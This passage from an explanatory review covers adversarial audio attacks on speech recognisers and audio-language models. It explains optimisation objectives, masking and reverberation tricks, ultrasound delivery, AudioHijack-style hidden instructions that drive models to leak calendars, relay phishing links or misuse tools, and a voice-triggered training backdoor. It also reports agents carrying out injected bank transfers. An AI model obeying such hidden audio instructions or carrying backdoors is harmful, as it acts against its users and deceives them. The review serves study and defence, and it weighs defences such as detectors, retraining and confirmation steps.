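### Hiding the change under louder sound

That later paper, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), replaced the limit on loudness with one based on masking.

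Suppose the carrier contains a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz. While it plays, a listener cannot hear anything below 40 dB at 1,100 Hz. The tone has no effect at 4,000 Hz, where the listener can hear anything above 5 dB. The attacker adds 35 dB of sound at both frequencies. At 1,100 Hz the addition is 5 dB too quiet to hear, and at 4,000 Hz it is 30 dB above the threshold and obvious. (The thresholds are invented for the example.) The two additions are equally strong, so a penalty on energy treats them alike. Qin and colleagues instead penalised only the audible excess:

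$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl(p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\bigr)$$

Here p is the level of the change in frequency band k, θ is the masking threshold that the carrier creates there, and K is the number of bands. With only the two bands in the example, the penalty is (0 + 30)/2 = 15. The attacker can lower the penalty by moving energy from 4,000 Hz to 1,100 Hz, provided the recogniser still outputs the target phrase.

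*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) had already used masking in a similar way, with thresholds borrowed from MP3 compression. The target was Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model. Partial reverse engineering of an Amazon Echo suggested that it used Kaldi too. The attack was white-box, with the audio fed to the recogniser as a file, and took less than two minutes for a ten-second recording.

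The tests included 100 attempts on speech and 100 on music at each of three settings, which differed in how far the change to the audio could exceed the masking thresholds. Between 91% and 98% of attempts succeeded, with the highest rate at the loosest setting. In a soundproof room, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered versions, and none of them picked up the hidden text.

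The transcription test shows that the command was hidden, but not that the change was inaudible. In a second test, 27 people compared altered recordings with the originals and usually rated the originals higher. Schönherr and colleagues point out that a real victim would have no original for comparison. Their measure of audible excess was lower for music than for speech, which makes music the better carrier.

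Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a speech recogniser that generates a transcript piece by piece instead of labelling each frame. They first found a small change to the audio that produced the target transcript, then adjusted it to fall below the masking thresholds. They increased the weight of the masking penalty while the attack kept working and reduced it when the attack failed. With white-box access and audio supplied as files, they made Lingvo output the full target sentence every time. They report that the changes were effectively imperceptible in a listening study.

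### Songs, loudspeakers and commercial services

A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone all distort the sound, and a finely tuned change may not survive that. One remedy is to include the distortion in the search. If T stands for a random distortion, the attacker minimises the average loss over many of them:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\bigl[\ell\bigl(T(x+\delta),\,t\bigr)\bigr]$$

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, applied a simple version of this idea by adding random noise to songs while they searched for a change that would hide a command. Like Schönherr and colleagues, they had white-box access to Kaldi. Without adding noise, they hid 12 commands in 26 songs, and Kaldi recognised every word of the commands when given the songs as files. The signal-to-noise ratio was between 14 and 18.6 dB, so the change had at most 4% of the song's power.

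For the over-the-air test, the researchers played songs that each contained one of two commands, recorded them from 1.5 metres away on an iPhone 6S and passed the recordings to Kaldi. Success ranged from 60% to 96%, depending on the speaker and the command. The researchers defined success as the share of words recognised, so a 90% rate does not necessarily mean that nine in ten commands were recognised in full. The signal-to-noise ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.7 dB. The researchers describe the change to the songs as slightly bigger, but at that ratio the added sound has about 70% as much power as the song.

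Yuan and colleagues surveyed 204 people online. Between 15% (soft music) and 28% (rock) noticed something abnormal in the file versions. In the over-the-air versions 65% did, though many blamed the speaker or a poor radio signal. Nobody identified a word of any hidden command, even after repeated listening. Someone who heard one of these songs in a shop might notice bad sound without suspecting an attack.

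When the researchers subtracted the original song and played only the sound they had added, the recogniser did not respond. When they started with silence instead of a song, the result worked but sounded much like the spoken command. They concluded that the song supplies part of each speech sound and the added sound supplies the rest.

Qin and colleagues simulated many room shapes and echoes but did not test their audio in a real room. *Imperio* (2019) also simulated rooms, then played the audio aloud. Its attacks on Kaldi worked in real rooms whose acoustics the attacker had not known, even without a direct path from speaker to microphone. Other attacks often give weaker results in physical tests.

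Audio prepared on an open model may also work on a closed commercial service, an effect called transfer. Yuan and colleagues tried their Kaldi songs on two products from iFLYTEK, a large Chinese speech company. "Open the door" and "good night" worked every time on both, while "airplane mode on" scored 66% on one and zero on the other. None of the songs they tried worked on DeepSpeech.

The attacker can also send trial recordings to the service and learn from its responses. Chen, Yuan and colleagues attacked commercial services this way in *Devil's Whisper* (2020). *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reports that their attack needed about 1,500 queries and had a success rate of about 50% for files. It gives the over-the-air rate only as below 100%. The attack relied on confidence scores, which indicate how likely each transcript is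 to be correct. Withholding those scores would not prevent every such attack, because the 2021 paper also reports one that needs only the final transcript and succeeded on services from Google, Microsoft and others.

The *Devil's Whisper* project page states that the attack also worked on Google Home, Siri, Amazon Echo and Cortana, and that people hear the audio as normal music. It also advises readers to test the samples on people who do not know the commands, because people hear the words more easily once they have read them.

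| Attack | Target | Access and input | Success | Listener evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | DeepSpeech | White-box, file | 100%, exact phrase | No test reported |
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi | White-box, file | 100% of words | 15–28% noticed something odd |
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi, through a phone microphone | White-box, over the air | 60–96% | 65% noticed something odd |
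| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi | White-box, file | 91–98%, exact phrase | Command not understood, change often audible in direct comparison |
| Qin and colleagues | Lingvo | White-box, file | 100%, full sentence | Study supports "effectively imperceptible" |
| *Devil's Whisper* | Commercial services | Black-box, file | About 50% | Developers' claim |

The near-perfect results all come from attacks with white-box access and file input. An attacker could realistically have both when a company runs an open recogniser on recordings that strangers send in, but has neither when attacking a smart speaker in someone's home.

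### Defences, and attackers who know about them

These attacks make very precise changes to the sound, so a defender can try to disrupt those changes. Carlini and colleagues tested a filter that deletes a random share of the samples before recognition. Deleting 8% lowered accuracy on ordinary speech by about one percentage point and cut recognition of their black-box commands from 42% to 27%, which left almost two thirds of the working attacks intact. Deleting 20% cut recognition of the commands to 7%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary speech by 14 points, which would annoy users.

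The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise the garbled sound. It caught 99.8% of the black-box commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of genuine commands. It caught only 69% of 51 white-box commands, a type it had not seen in training.

Other defences compare two transcripts of the same recording. Yuan and colleagues lowered the sampling rate and checked whether the words changed. At 70% of the original rate, the hidden command survived in none of the file attacks and 8% of the over-the-air attacks. Ordinary commands survived 91% of the time, so about one genuine command in eleven would raise a false alarm. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), a paper on audio puzzles that distinguish people from machines, describes a related check by Yang and colleagues, which transcribes part of the recording separately and compares the result with the transcript of the whole. Real speech should give matching words,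 but a change tuned to the full recording may not work on only part of it.

*WaveGuard* (2021) turned this comparison into a general detector. It transforms the audio, for instance by filtering it, lowering its sampling rate or rounding its samples more coarsely, and raises an alarm if the transcript changes too much. According to aaeCAPTCHA, WaveGuard detected audio from four recent attacks with high success rates.

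A high detection rate on existing attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who has read the paper describing it. Adaptive evaluation tests the defence against that attacker. If the defence applies a transformation D before recognition, the attacker minimises the loss on D(x + δ). If a detector compares the transcripts from before and after the transformation, the attacker can search for audio that is transcribed as the target phrase both times.

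Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack to withstand two simple defences, random noise and MP3 compression. Adding faint random noise normally destroyed the attack, but a version designed to withstand noise worked with a change about 10 dB louder. For MP3 compression, the increase was about 15 dB. MP3's rounding steps also give the attacker no useful information about how to adjust the audio, so Carlini and Wagner calculated each adjustment as if compression had left the sound unchanged, which was accurate enough on average.

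An extra 15 dB makes the change more than five times larger in amplitude, so compression still helped by making the attack easier to hear. Schönherr and colleagues expected training a recogniser on MP3 audio to have a similar effect, forcing attacks into the audible range without removing the weakness. That could be enough when there are people in the room, but it would not help when an agent fetches a recording that nobody plays.

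Adding noise and checking for a changed transcript defeated Yuan and colleagues' file attack but not their over-the-air attack, which they had built to tolerate noise. Lowering the sampling rate worked well, but they did not build an attack to tolerate it, so the result does not show whether the defence would stop an attacker who plans for it. The random filter from 2016 was not tested against such an attacker either. Carlini and colleagues hoped its randomness would help, since an attacker cannot predict which samples it will delete, but an attacker can search for a change to the audio that works on average across many random deletions.

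WaveGuard has the best claim to have survived an adaptive test. It reports that its detector withstood a fully informed attacker when the detector rebuilt the audio from a description based on human hearing. The attacker then has to alter features that people also use, which is harder to do without listeners noticing. However, the designers ran this test themselves, on recognisers of that period.

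In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial audio while training the recogniser and teach it to transcribe that audio correctly. Yuan and colleagues note that this generalises poorly, so a model trained on one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another.

### Whisper and other current recognisers

DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo are no longer typical of the recognisers in new products. OpenAI's Whisper is a large network that was trained on far more varied speech and generates text one piece at a time. Two papers from 2026 appear to reach different conclusions about whether attacks transfer to and from Whisper.

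*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) prepared attacks on two CTC recognisers and tested them on Whisper-small. Across four attack methods and 12 configurations, Whisper-small's word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%. Because all four methods failed, the paper attributes the result to Whisper's architecture. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues found in 2018 that songs altered to fool Kaldi failed on DeepSpeech.

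*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack developed on Whisper-small. It alters the features that a speech model extracts and rebuilds the sound with a neural network, so it is not limited to adding a faint perturbation to the waveform. The altered speech also caused errors on smaller and larger versions of Whisper, in tests that included adversarial training and preprocessing defences, and on two CTC recognisers. People transcribing the altered speech got only 5.47% of words wrong.

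The two results are compatible, because audio made for older designs may not affect Whisper even if audio made for Whisper can affect both. The papers also used different methods, which may explain part of the difference. The first result is only a small obstacle for an attacker, because OpenAI has published Whisper's parameters and attackers can make audio for it directly. *Hearing the Unspoken* leaves open how well white-box attacks on Whisper can work.

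Both papers measured transcription errors, which are much easier to cause than a chosen command. Such errors can disrupt a meeting summary, but they do not make an assistant send an email. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) gives another example of transcription errors. Whisper Large transcribed a sentence about a woman roaming around a park as text about the Olympics and watching people. The word error rate was 250%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. Random noise caused an error rate of only 10% on the same sentence.

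*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) studied short audio snippets that suppress Whisper's output when placed before a recording. Whisper stops transcribing when it generates a special end marker, so an attacker has to force only that marker instead of a whole sentence. Earlier work had shown that one snippet could silence the model on many recordings. Carlini and Wagner had also found that silence was the easiest result to force on DeepSpeech. An attacker could use such a snippet to keep speech out of a transcript that a moderator or safety filter relies on.

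The 2018 optimisation method therefore still applies to current recognisers, but the old success rates do not. The 100% success rate on DeepSpeech does not show how often an attacker could force Whisper to output a chosen sentence, or how loud the change to the audio would have to be. The 2025 and 2026 results described here do not show this either, because they concern wrong or missing text. An audio-language model may be an easier target, because the attacker needs it to take a particular action, not to produce a particular transcript.

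## Hidden instructions to models that act on what they hear

A wrong transcript harms someone only if a person or program relies on it. A voice agent can act on what it hears, so an attacker can try to make it do something harmful directly, such as send an email that reveals the user's calendar. Audio-language models make this easier because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and the recording as one input, and they cannot reliably separate instructions from material to process.

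Auditory prompt injection exploits this confusion. Suppose a user uploads a recording of a meeting and asks for a summary. An attacker has altered the recording but can't see or change the request, and doesn't know whether the user will type or speak it. The user may also listen to the recording and will probably read the reply. The alteration therefore has to work with requests the attacker has never seen, without making the user suspicious.

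In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker, so they control the whole input and don't need to hide the attack from anyone. Researchers have got many audio-language models to give harmful answers with spoken prompts, edited speech or optimised sound. Developers try to prevent jailbreaks by training models to refuse harmful requests, but this may not stop a hidden instruction to send an email, because sending an email is not harmful in itself. Chen and colleagues point out that a hijacked response can comply with a model's safety policy and still harm the user.

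### Putting the instruction in the model's own reply

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attack on PandaGPT, an open-source chatbot that accepts sounds and images. The researchers ruled out two simpler methods. Adding a spoken instruction to the recording did not work. They also considered altering the sound until the model represented it internally like a written instruction, but the sound encoder and the language model had been trained separately and represented things differently. The encoder also compressed a whole recording into a vector the size of a single text token, which left little room for an instruction.

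The method that worked was the kind of search for a small change that Carlini and Wagner had used on DeepSpeech, with the model's reply as the target instead of a transcript:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\bigl(M(q,\; x+\delta),\; r\bigr)$$

Here M is the model, q is the user's question and r is the reply the attacker wants. As before, x is the recording, δ is the change and L is the loss. The attacker doesn't know q, so they use likely questions such as "Can you describe this sound?"

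If the attacker only wants the model to pass on a phishing message, r can be that message. To influence the rest of the conversation, the attacker makes r an instruction, worded as if the model had decided to follow it. A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Its second reply is therefore

$$r_2 = M(q_1,\; x+\delta,\; r,\; q_2)$$

The altered sound only has to control the model's first reply. After that, the instruction is part of the conversation as ordinary text. In one example, researchers altered a recording to hide an instruction to mention Italy, and PandaGPT followed it.

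Bagdasaryan and colleagues presented these as proofs of concept, with examples rather than success rates, and did not limit how loud the change to the audio could be. The user could also read the instruction in the model's first reply. The paper's more lasting contribution was to consider attacks that reach the model through its user. Even a chatbot without internet access is exposed if its user gives it a recording from someone else.

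### How AudioHijack works

Chen and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on models of different designs, wouldn't sound suspicious, and wouldn't require knowing the user's request in advance. They presented the result, a white-box attack called AudioHijack, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

For a tool attack, the target reply is either a sentence agreeing to the attacker's task or the text of the tool call itself. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so once it has written that it will email the calendar, a matching tool call is likely to follow. The application then executes that call as it would any other. If the sound instead makes the model write the tool call directly, the attack depends even less on the model following a request.

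The search depends on measuring how each small change to the sound affects the reply. Models that turn audio into discrete tokens make this difficult, because they match each stretch of sound to the nearest entry in a codebook. Suppose two entries lie at distances of 1.0 and 1.2 from a stretch of sound, and the attacker wants the second. A change that brings the second entry to 1.1 is progress, but the model still picks the first, so the progress doesn't show in its output. AudioHijack calculates its adjustments as if the model had blended the entries, giving nearer ones more weight. In a simplified version, the same change raises the second entry's share of the blend from 45% to about 48%, so the attacker can see that it helped. The model itself still receives a single entry, as in normal use.

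Chen and colleagues handled unknown requests by searching for a change that worked on average across many sample requests, much as earlier researchers had averaged over room echoes.

They also steered the model's attention. When a language model generates a token, it gives a weight to each earlier token, and these weights determine how much each one influences the result. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on the recording leaves less for the user's request and everything else. In failed attacks, the researchers found that the user's request had drawn attention away from the altered sound. They therefore added a penalty:

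$$L_{\text{att}} = \max(\kappa - W,\; 0)$$

W is the average share of attention the recording receives while the model writes the target reply, and κ is the minimum share the attacker wants. To use invented numbers, if κ were 0.10 and W were 0.04, the penalty would be 0.06. The penalty is zero once W reaches κ.

An ablation test on Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral AI, compared the two techniques. Audio made for one request succeeded with new requests between 18% and 65% of the time, depending on the misbehaviour, while audio made for many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time for every misbehaviour. Adding the attention penalty raised success by 11 to 33 percentage points for audio made for one request, but by only 1 to 14 points for audio made for many. Training on many requests therefore seems to explain most of the attack's success with new ones.

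### Passing as reverberation

Earlier attacks added a faint sound to the recording. AudioHijack instead changes the recording's echoes. A room adds delayed, weaker copies of a sound, which can be written as a convolution:

$$\hat{x}(t) = \sum_{\tau} k(\tau)\, x(t-\tau)$$

Each value k(τ) gives the strength of the echo that arrives after a delay of τ. The search starts from the echo pattern of a real room and adjusts it separately for each short stretch of the recording. A penalty keeps the result close to what the original would sound like in that room. This method helps the attacker by leaving no hiss in long pauses, because an echo of silence is still silence.

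The altered recordings had signal-to-noise ratios of 28.6 to 30.1 dB, compared with 22.2 to 27.2 dB for an attack that added sound and penalised its energy. Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with attacks that hide the change under louder sounds, because earlier work had found that simple filtering could remove changes hidden this way.

The researchers measured the ratio for AudioHijack against a version of the recording that already had the room's echo, not against the original. The figures therefore leave out the most audible part of the change, the echo that makes the recording sound as if it came from a different room. A user who hasn't heard the original may well not find this odd. But the paper reports no listening test, so its claim that the change is imperceptible rests on calculated scores and the researchers' judgement.

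### Results on 13 models

Chen and colleagues tested attacks on 13 audio-language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The attacks made models misbehave in six ways: claiming that they could not hear the audio, refusing ordinary requests, stating falsehoods, passing on phishing links, adopting a new persona or misusing tools. For the five that involved no tools, the researchers tried ten target replies on each model, each with 100 requests not used in the search, for a total of 13,000 trials. Three language models judged whether each response showed the intended misbehaviour. The average success rate for these five ranged from 84% to 94%.

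SpeechGPT was much harder to attack, with success rates between 15% and 42%. It has only 1,000 audio tokens, while two other models that use discrete tokens have more than 16,300 each. A smaller set gives the attacker fewer ways to adjust what the model receives. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated the planted falsehood and then corrected it.

Only three of the models could use tools. The researchers gave them tools for searching the web, downloading files, reading a calendar and sending email. The table shows how often each attack succeeded when the target reply was a sentence agreeing to the task.

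| Unauthorised task | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Success was usually higher when the target was the tool call itself. For the file download, the success rate rose from 86% to 100% on Ultravox and from 89% to 95% on Voxtral-Mini. The two-step calendar attack can't use a ready-made call, because the email has to include whatever the calendar returns.

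The paper's headline range of 79% to 96% covers all six kinds of misbehaviour, and both figures come from the tool tests. The 79% is the average of the three results for the calendar attack, and Voxtral-Mini's result lowers it. That model gave the target reply in 89% of trials but completed the task in only 59%, largely because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

Asking for confirmation helped even though Chen and colleagues had not set it up as a defence. The 59% may be too optimistic for real use, because the test counted an unanswered question as a failed attack, while a distracted user might say yes. The model also wrote the question itself, and the attacker was already steering the model's output, so an attacker could try to make audio that suppresses the question. If the application asked for confirmation before executing any email call, that step would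 not depend on what the model writes.

The attack worked less often in longer recordings. The researchers altered 15 seconds of audio within longer clips to try to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model, respond that it could not hear anything. Success fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip, only 5% of its length, raised success to 89%. An hour-long meeting might need a longer alteration, but the researchers did not test clips longer than ten minutes because they ran out of computer memory.

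More randomness in the model's output also made the attacks less successful, particularly for tool calls, which fail if their format is wrong. Adding randomness would be a poor defence, because legitimate tool calls need the correct format too.

### Microsoft's and Mistral's services

The researchers then sent their audio to three models that Microsoft and Mistral offer as online services. They had downloadable versions of two, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. For the third, Voxtral-Small, they used audio made for Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model.

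| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses ordinary requests | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States falsehoods | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a new persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are mostly lower than those on the researchers' own machines, but they still overstate the attack's success. For each misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues selected 50 trials that had already succeeded locally, so the table shows only how often a working attack carried over. The phishing attack did worst on Voxtral-Small, probably because a link has to be exact. Even so, tool misuse worked 41% of the time on a model whose parameters the attack had not used. This suggests a shared audio encoder can be enough for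 an attack to transfer.

Chen and colleagues reported the weakness to both companies. According to Futurism, Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In a statement reprinted by Futurism, Microsoft thanked the researchers and said the study had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". The company added that developers usually build models into applications and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding further protection.

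Microsoft's description of the study is fair. The researchers supplied the tool definitions, sent audio straight to the models, and acknowledge that they did not test complete platforms or devices. But Microsoft does not dispute in its statement that the model can be hijacked. It leaves protection to each developer, and a developer who connects the model to an email account without adding a check would have little protection.

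Futurism describes a background video taking over a nearby phone, which goes beyond the experiments. The researchers supplied the audio as files and did not report playing it through a loudspeaker.

### Defences that Chen and colleagues tested

The simplest defence was a warning in the prompt that described auditory prompt injection, gave examples, and told the model to ignore injected instructions. On Voxtral-Mini, this lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most misbehaviours, with larger drops for refusals and phishing. The warning failed even though the attacker had not prepared for it.

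They also asked the model to check whether its response matched the user's request. This check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal responses. It was better at spotting openly malicious responses. It was almost useless when the model had refused a request or claimed that it could not hear, since a model that was not under attack might say the same.

Another detector hid some of the audio tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. AudioHijack makes a model unusually confident in the altered sound, so hiding a few tokens affects its predictions less than with normal audio. The detector's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal recording, was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how many tokens it hid. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. At the detector's best setting, a threshold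 that missed 21% of attacks would also flag 21% of normal recordings, far too many for everyday use.

They also adapted WaveGuard, which normally compares transcripts. An audio-language model need not produce transcripts, so they compared the model's predictions instead. All the versions they tried scored below 0.6. That is a poor result for this adaptation, but it is weak evidence about how WaveGuard performs on the speech recognisers it was designed for.

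The best detector used the shift in attention that the attack relies on. It compared attention to the recording with attention to the user's request across all parts of the model, then used a simple classifier to separate attacks from normal use. It caught 93% of attacks (recall), and 98% of its alarms were real (precision).

Chen and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the detector and steered attention less strongly. The detector's recall fell to 69% and its precision to 90%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. If the original attack worked 90% of the time and the detector was equally likely to catch successful and failed attempts, about 6% of attempts would both succeed and escape detection. With weaker steering and a success rate of 80%, about 25% would.

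The test was fairly gentle because the attacker minimized only one objective. A stronger attacker could also search for audio that lowers the detector's score. The detector also needs the model's internal attention weights, so a company that runs the model could use it, but a developer who reaches the model through an API usually could not.

### A trigger planted during training

AudioHijack needs altered audio to reach an unmodified model. An attacker who can tamper with the model during training can instead plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces a chosen output whenever a trigger appears. Earlier audio backdoors used triggers such as an ultrasonic tone or a burst of noise, so the attacker still had to get a sound to the victim's microphone. In *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026), researchers at Imperial College London used a particular person's natural voice as the trigger, so the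 attacker doesn't have to do anything after the victim installs the model.

The researchers fine-tuned speech models in two stages. They first trained a model to identify speakers while it continued to transcribe them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcription}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}$$

The constant λ sets the weight given to speaker identification. The researchers then trained the model to give a chosen output for one person's speech and correct transcripts for everyone else's. They used two minutes of that person's real speech and 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning tool, then tested the model on real recordings from other sessions.

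The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The backdoored Whisper-medium model replaced her words with a fixed phrase in 90.2% of her clips and did the same in 1.7% of other speakers' clips. When four other actors were the targets, the backdoor worked between 49.9% and 67.7% of the time. Results also varied widely between training runs. A subtler version, which reversed Dench's meaning by adding or removing a "not", worked on 35% of the clips where such a change was possible. The success rate fell to 12.6% when the researchers skipped the speaker-identification stage, which suggests this stage matters most when the output depends on what the person says.

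For the test with tools, the researchers trained the model to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to whatever Dench said. Whisper-medium inserted the request in 93.2% of her clips, and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio-language model used for transcription, did so in 77.4%. The researchers gave the transcripts to language-model agents in a simulated bank. The table shows how often each agent made the transfer when the request was in the transcript.

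| Agent | Transcripts from Whisper-medium | Transcripts from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures, 96.9% for insertion and up to 87.5% for transfers. If the transcripts were typical, multiplying the rates for the two stages for Whisper-medium suggests that 45% to 77% of Dench's clips would have led to a transfer, depending on the agent. Little marked the request as suspicious, because it arrived as part of the user's own message. GPT-4o's average of 57.3% is uncertain because the standard deviation across three training runs was 40.7 points.

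Detectors that look for altered sound can't catch this attack, because the speaker's voice is genuine and unaltered. But in a cascade, the added request appears in the transcript, though nothing there shows what triggered it. A rule that stops unexpected payments could catch it. A developer could also compare the transcript with one from an independent recogniser, which should not contain the extra sentence.

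Retraining on ordinary, clean speech was the most effective defence the researchers tested. With Whisper-medium, it reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.3% or less for both speakers they tried, and it did not need recordings of the target. It was less effective with Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, where retraining on one set of clean speech lowered the average success rate only from about 46% to 32%. The researchers did not test a backdoor designed to survive retraining.

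Disguising the speaker's voice before transcription also worked as a defense at first. One method cut the attack's success rate on Whisper-medium to 7.3% for Dev Patel and 3.4% for Naomi Watts. When the attacker included disguised speech in the training data, the rates rose back to 74.0% and 99.1%.

The tampering raised Whisper-medium's word error rate on clean speech from 6.7% to 13.2% on a standard multilingual test, which is one sign a buyer could look for. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026) therefore advises companies to compare a fine-tuned model with the original before using it. It also recommends confirming payments through a separate channel, which would help against AudioHijack too, since neither attack gives the attacker control of that channel.

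## How well the attacks work outside the laboratory

A published success rate comes from an experiment in which the researchers have already arranged most of what an attacker would need. Suppose someone wants a phone on a kitchen counter to send a message. The sound has to survive the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. The assistant has to be listening, either because it accepted a wake phrase or because the owner has a session open. If the attack exploits a trained model, the phone has to use that model or a close relative. The action must not need a further check, and nobody must notice the spoken reply in time to stop it. The chance that all of this happens is a product:

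$$P = p_{\text{signal}} \times p_{\text{listening}} \times p_{\text{model}} \times p_{\text{no check}} \times p_{\text{unnoticed}}$$

Each factor is the chance that one condition holds, given that the earlier ones did. If every factor were 80%, the attack would succeed 33% of the time. Most experiments measure one or two of these factors and set the others to 1.

An attack with a low chance of success can still be dangerous if it is easy to repeat. If a hidden command worked on only 1% of the assistants that processed it, it would succeed on about 100 out of 10,000.

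### Ultrasound against newer phones

*Sirens' Whisper* did not establish whether Siri on a fairly recent iPhone would obey an inaudible command. Ning, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, tested complete assistants on 12 devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro running iOS 17 and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. They achieved a long range with equipment that fits in a travel bag by using an acoustic metamaterial, a structure whose shape filters and directs sound.

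The researchers tested the command "Send a message to Jack" 30 times per device in each round. The command worked on the iPhone 14 Pro 90% of the time at 9.2 metres, and the success rate across all the assistants averaged 76% at 8.85 metres. The researchers then made conditions harder and recorded the greatest distance at which more than half of the attempts still worked.

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
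| Background noise of 70–75 dB, like a noisy office or city traffic | 7–8 m |
| Someone walking back and forth in the sound's path (iPhone 14 Pro) | 7.6 m |
| Owner walking at 1 m/s with the phone in hand | 6.2 m |
| Owner walking at 1.5 m/s with the phone in a pocket | 4.1 m |

They also asked 42 people aged 8 to 30 to listen for leaked sound in a very quiet room. Only a few heard anything, and only within half a metre of the device. Because this test included children and teenagers, it is better evidence of inaudibility than the *Sirens' Whisper* listening test, which had only adults.

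Solid objects still limit these attacks. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that walls, windows and curtains weaken the ultrasound too much for their device to work reliably. *SUAD* (2025), a paper on sending ultrasound through solid surfaces, notes that the earlier attack with a large speaker array also needs a clear line of sight. An attacker outside a closed kitchen window would probably fail.

The researchers also assumed that the phone was idle, that its owner was not looking at it and that the attacker could clone the owner's voice. Their system begins by turning down the assistant's volume. Under these conditions, most of the "listening" and "unnoticed" factors favour the attacker. If the owner is looking elsewhere half the time and the clone passes the voice check 70% of the time, the 76% falls to about 27% for an attacker who picks a random moment, although one who can see the owner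 would not pick at random.

Their system sends each command five times. The attempts are unlikely to be independent, because if a phone's microphone responds poorly to ultrasound, or its voice check rejects the cloned voice, all five will probably fail. If they were independent, a 76% chance per attempt would give a 99.9% chance that at least one worked.

The only actions tested were sending a message and placing a call. Ning and colleagues mention purchases and bank transfers as possible targets but did not measure how often a confirmation step or a locked screen would prevent them.

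### Rooms, cars and telephone lines

Adversarial audio has more trouble in real rooms because it depends on a precise change to the sound. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 18 attacks on speech and speaker recognition. Eleven of them aimed for a chosen result using audio that sounded clean to people, and the survey lists only three of those as working over the air, all from two metres or less. The list omits *Imperio*, which also worked in real rooms. The survey puts an average American room at 11 by 16 feet, or about six metres from corner to corner. A hidden command in a song might therefore work from a television next to a smart speaker but not from one across the room.

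In a car, the stereo is close to the microphone, so distance should matter less, but engine and road noise could still mask the change made to the audio. There is little direct evidence about cars. Zhang and colleagues' 2017 test on an Audi used ultrasound from 10 cm away, so it is weak evidence about attacks hidden in a song on the radio.

Telephone networks add static, compress the voice and lose or delay parts of the signal. In a 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues found only one attack that worked over a telephone network. It could make the transcript wrong, but the attacker could not control what the transcript said. Later attacks may do better.

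An attacker also has less reason to hide a malicious request when calling a call centre, because a caller who reaches an automated agent can say it aloud. Hidden audio would be useful mainly if a human employee were also listening, or if an agent later processed recordings that employees had already heard.

Two newer papers show that altered speech can still cause errors after it is played through a loudspeaker. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, researchers played altered versions of 100 recorded sentences to smartphones and passed the phones' recordings to a recogniser. It got 78.23% of the words wrong, compared with 7.45% when they played the unaltered sentences the same way. The phones faced the loudspeaker indoors with the volume fixed, and the researchers left other rooms, distances and noise levels for later work.

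*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes AudioShield, a privacy tool that alters people's speech so that commercial recognisers can't transcribe it correctly. Its developers played altered clips to Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri, and report that AudioShield worked on all three, though less often at greater distances. They used only ten clips for each method they compared, which is too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Some competing methods added so much noise that Alexa didn't recognise any speech.

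Both tests counted any wrong transcript as a success, so they give little idea of how often an assistant would obey a chosen command.

### Does the attack fit the model?

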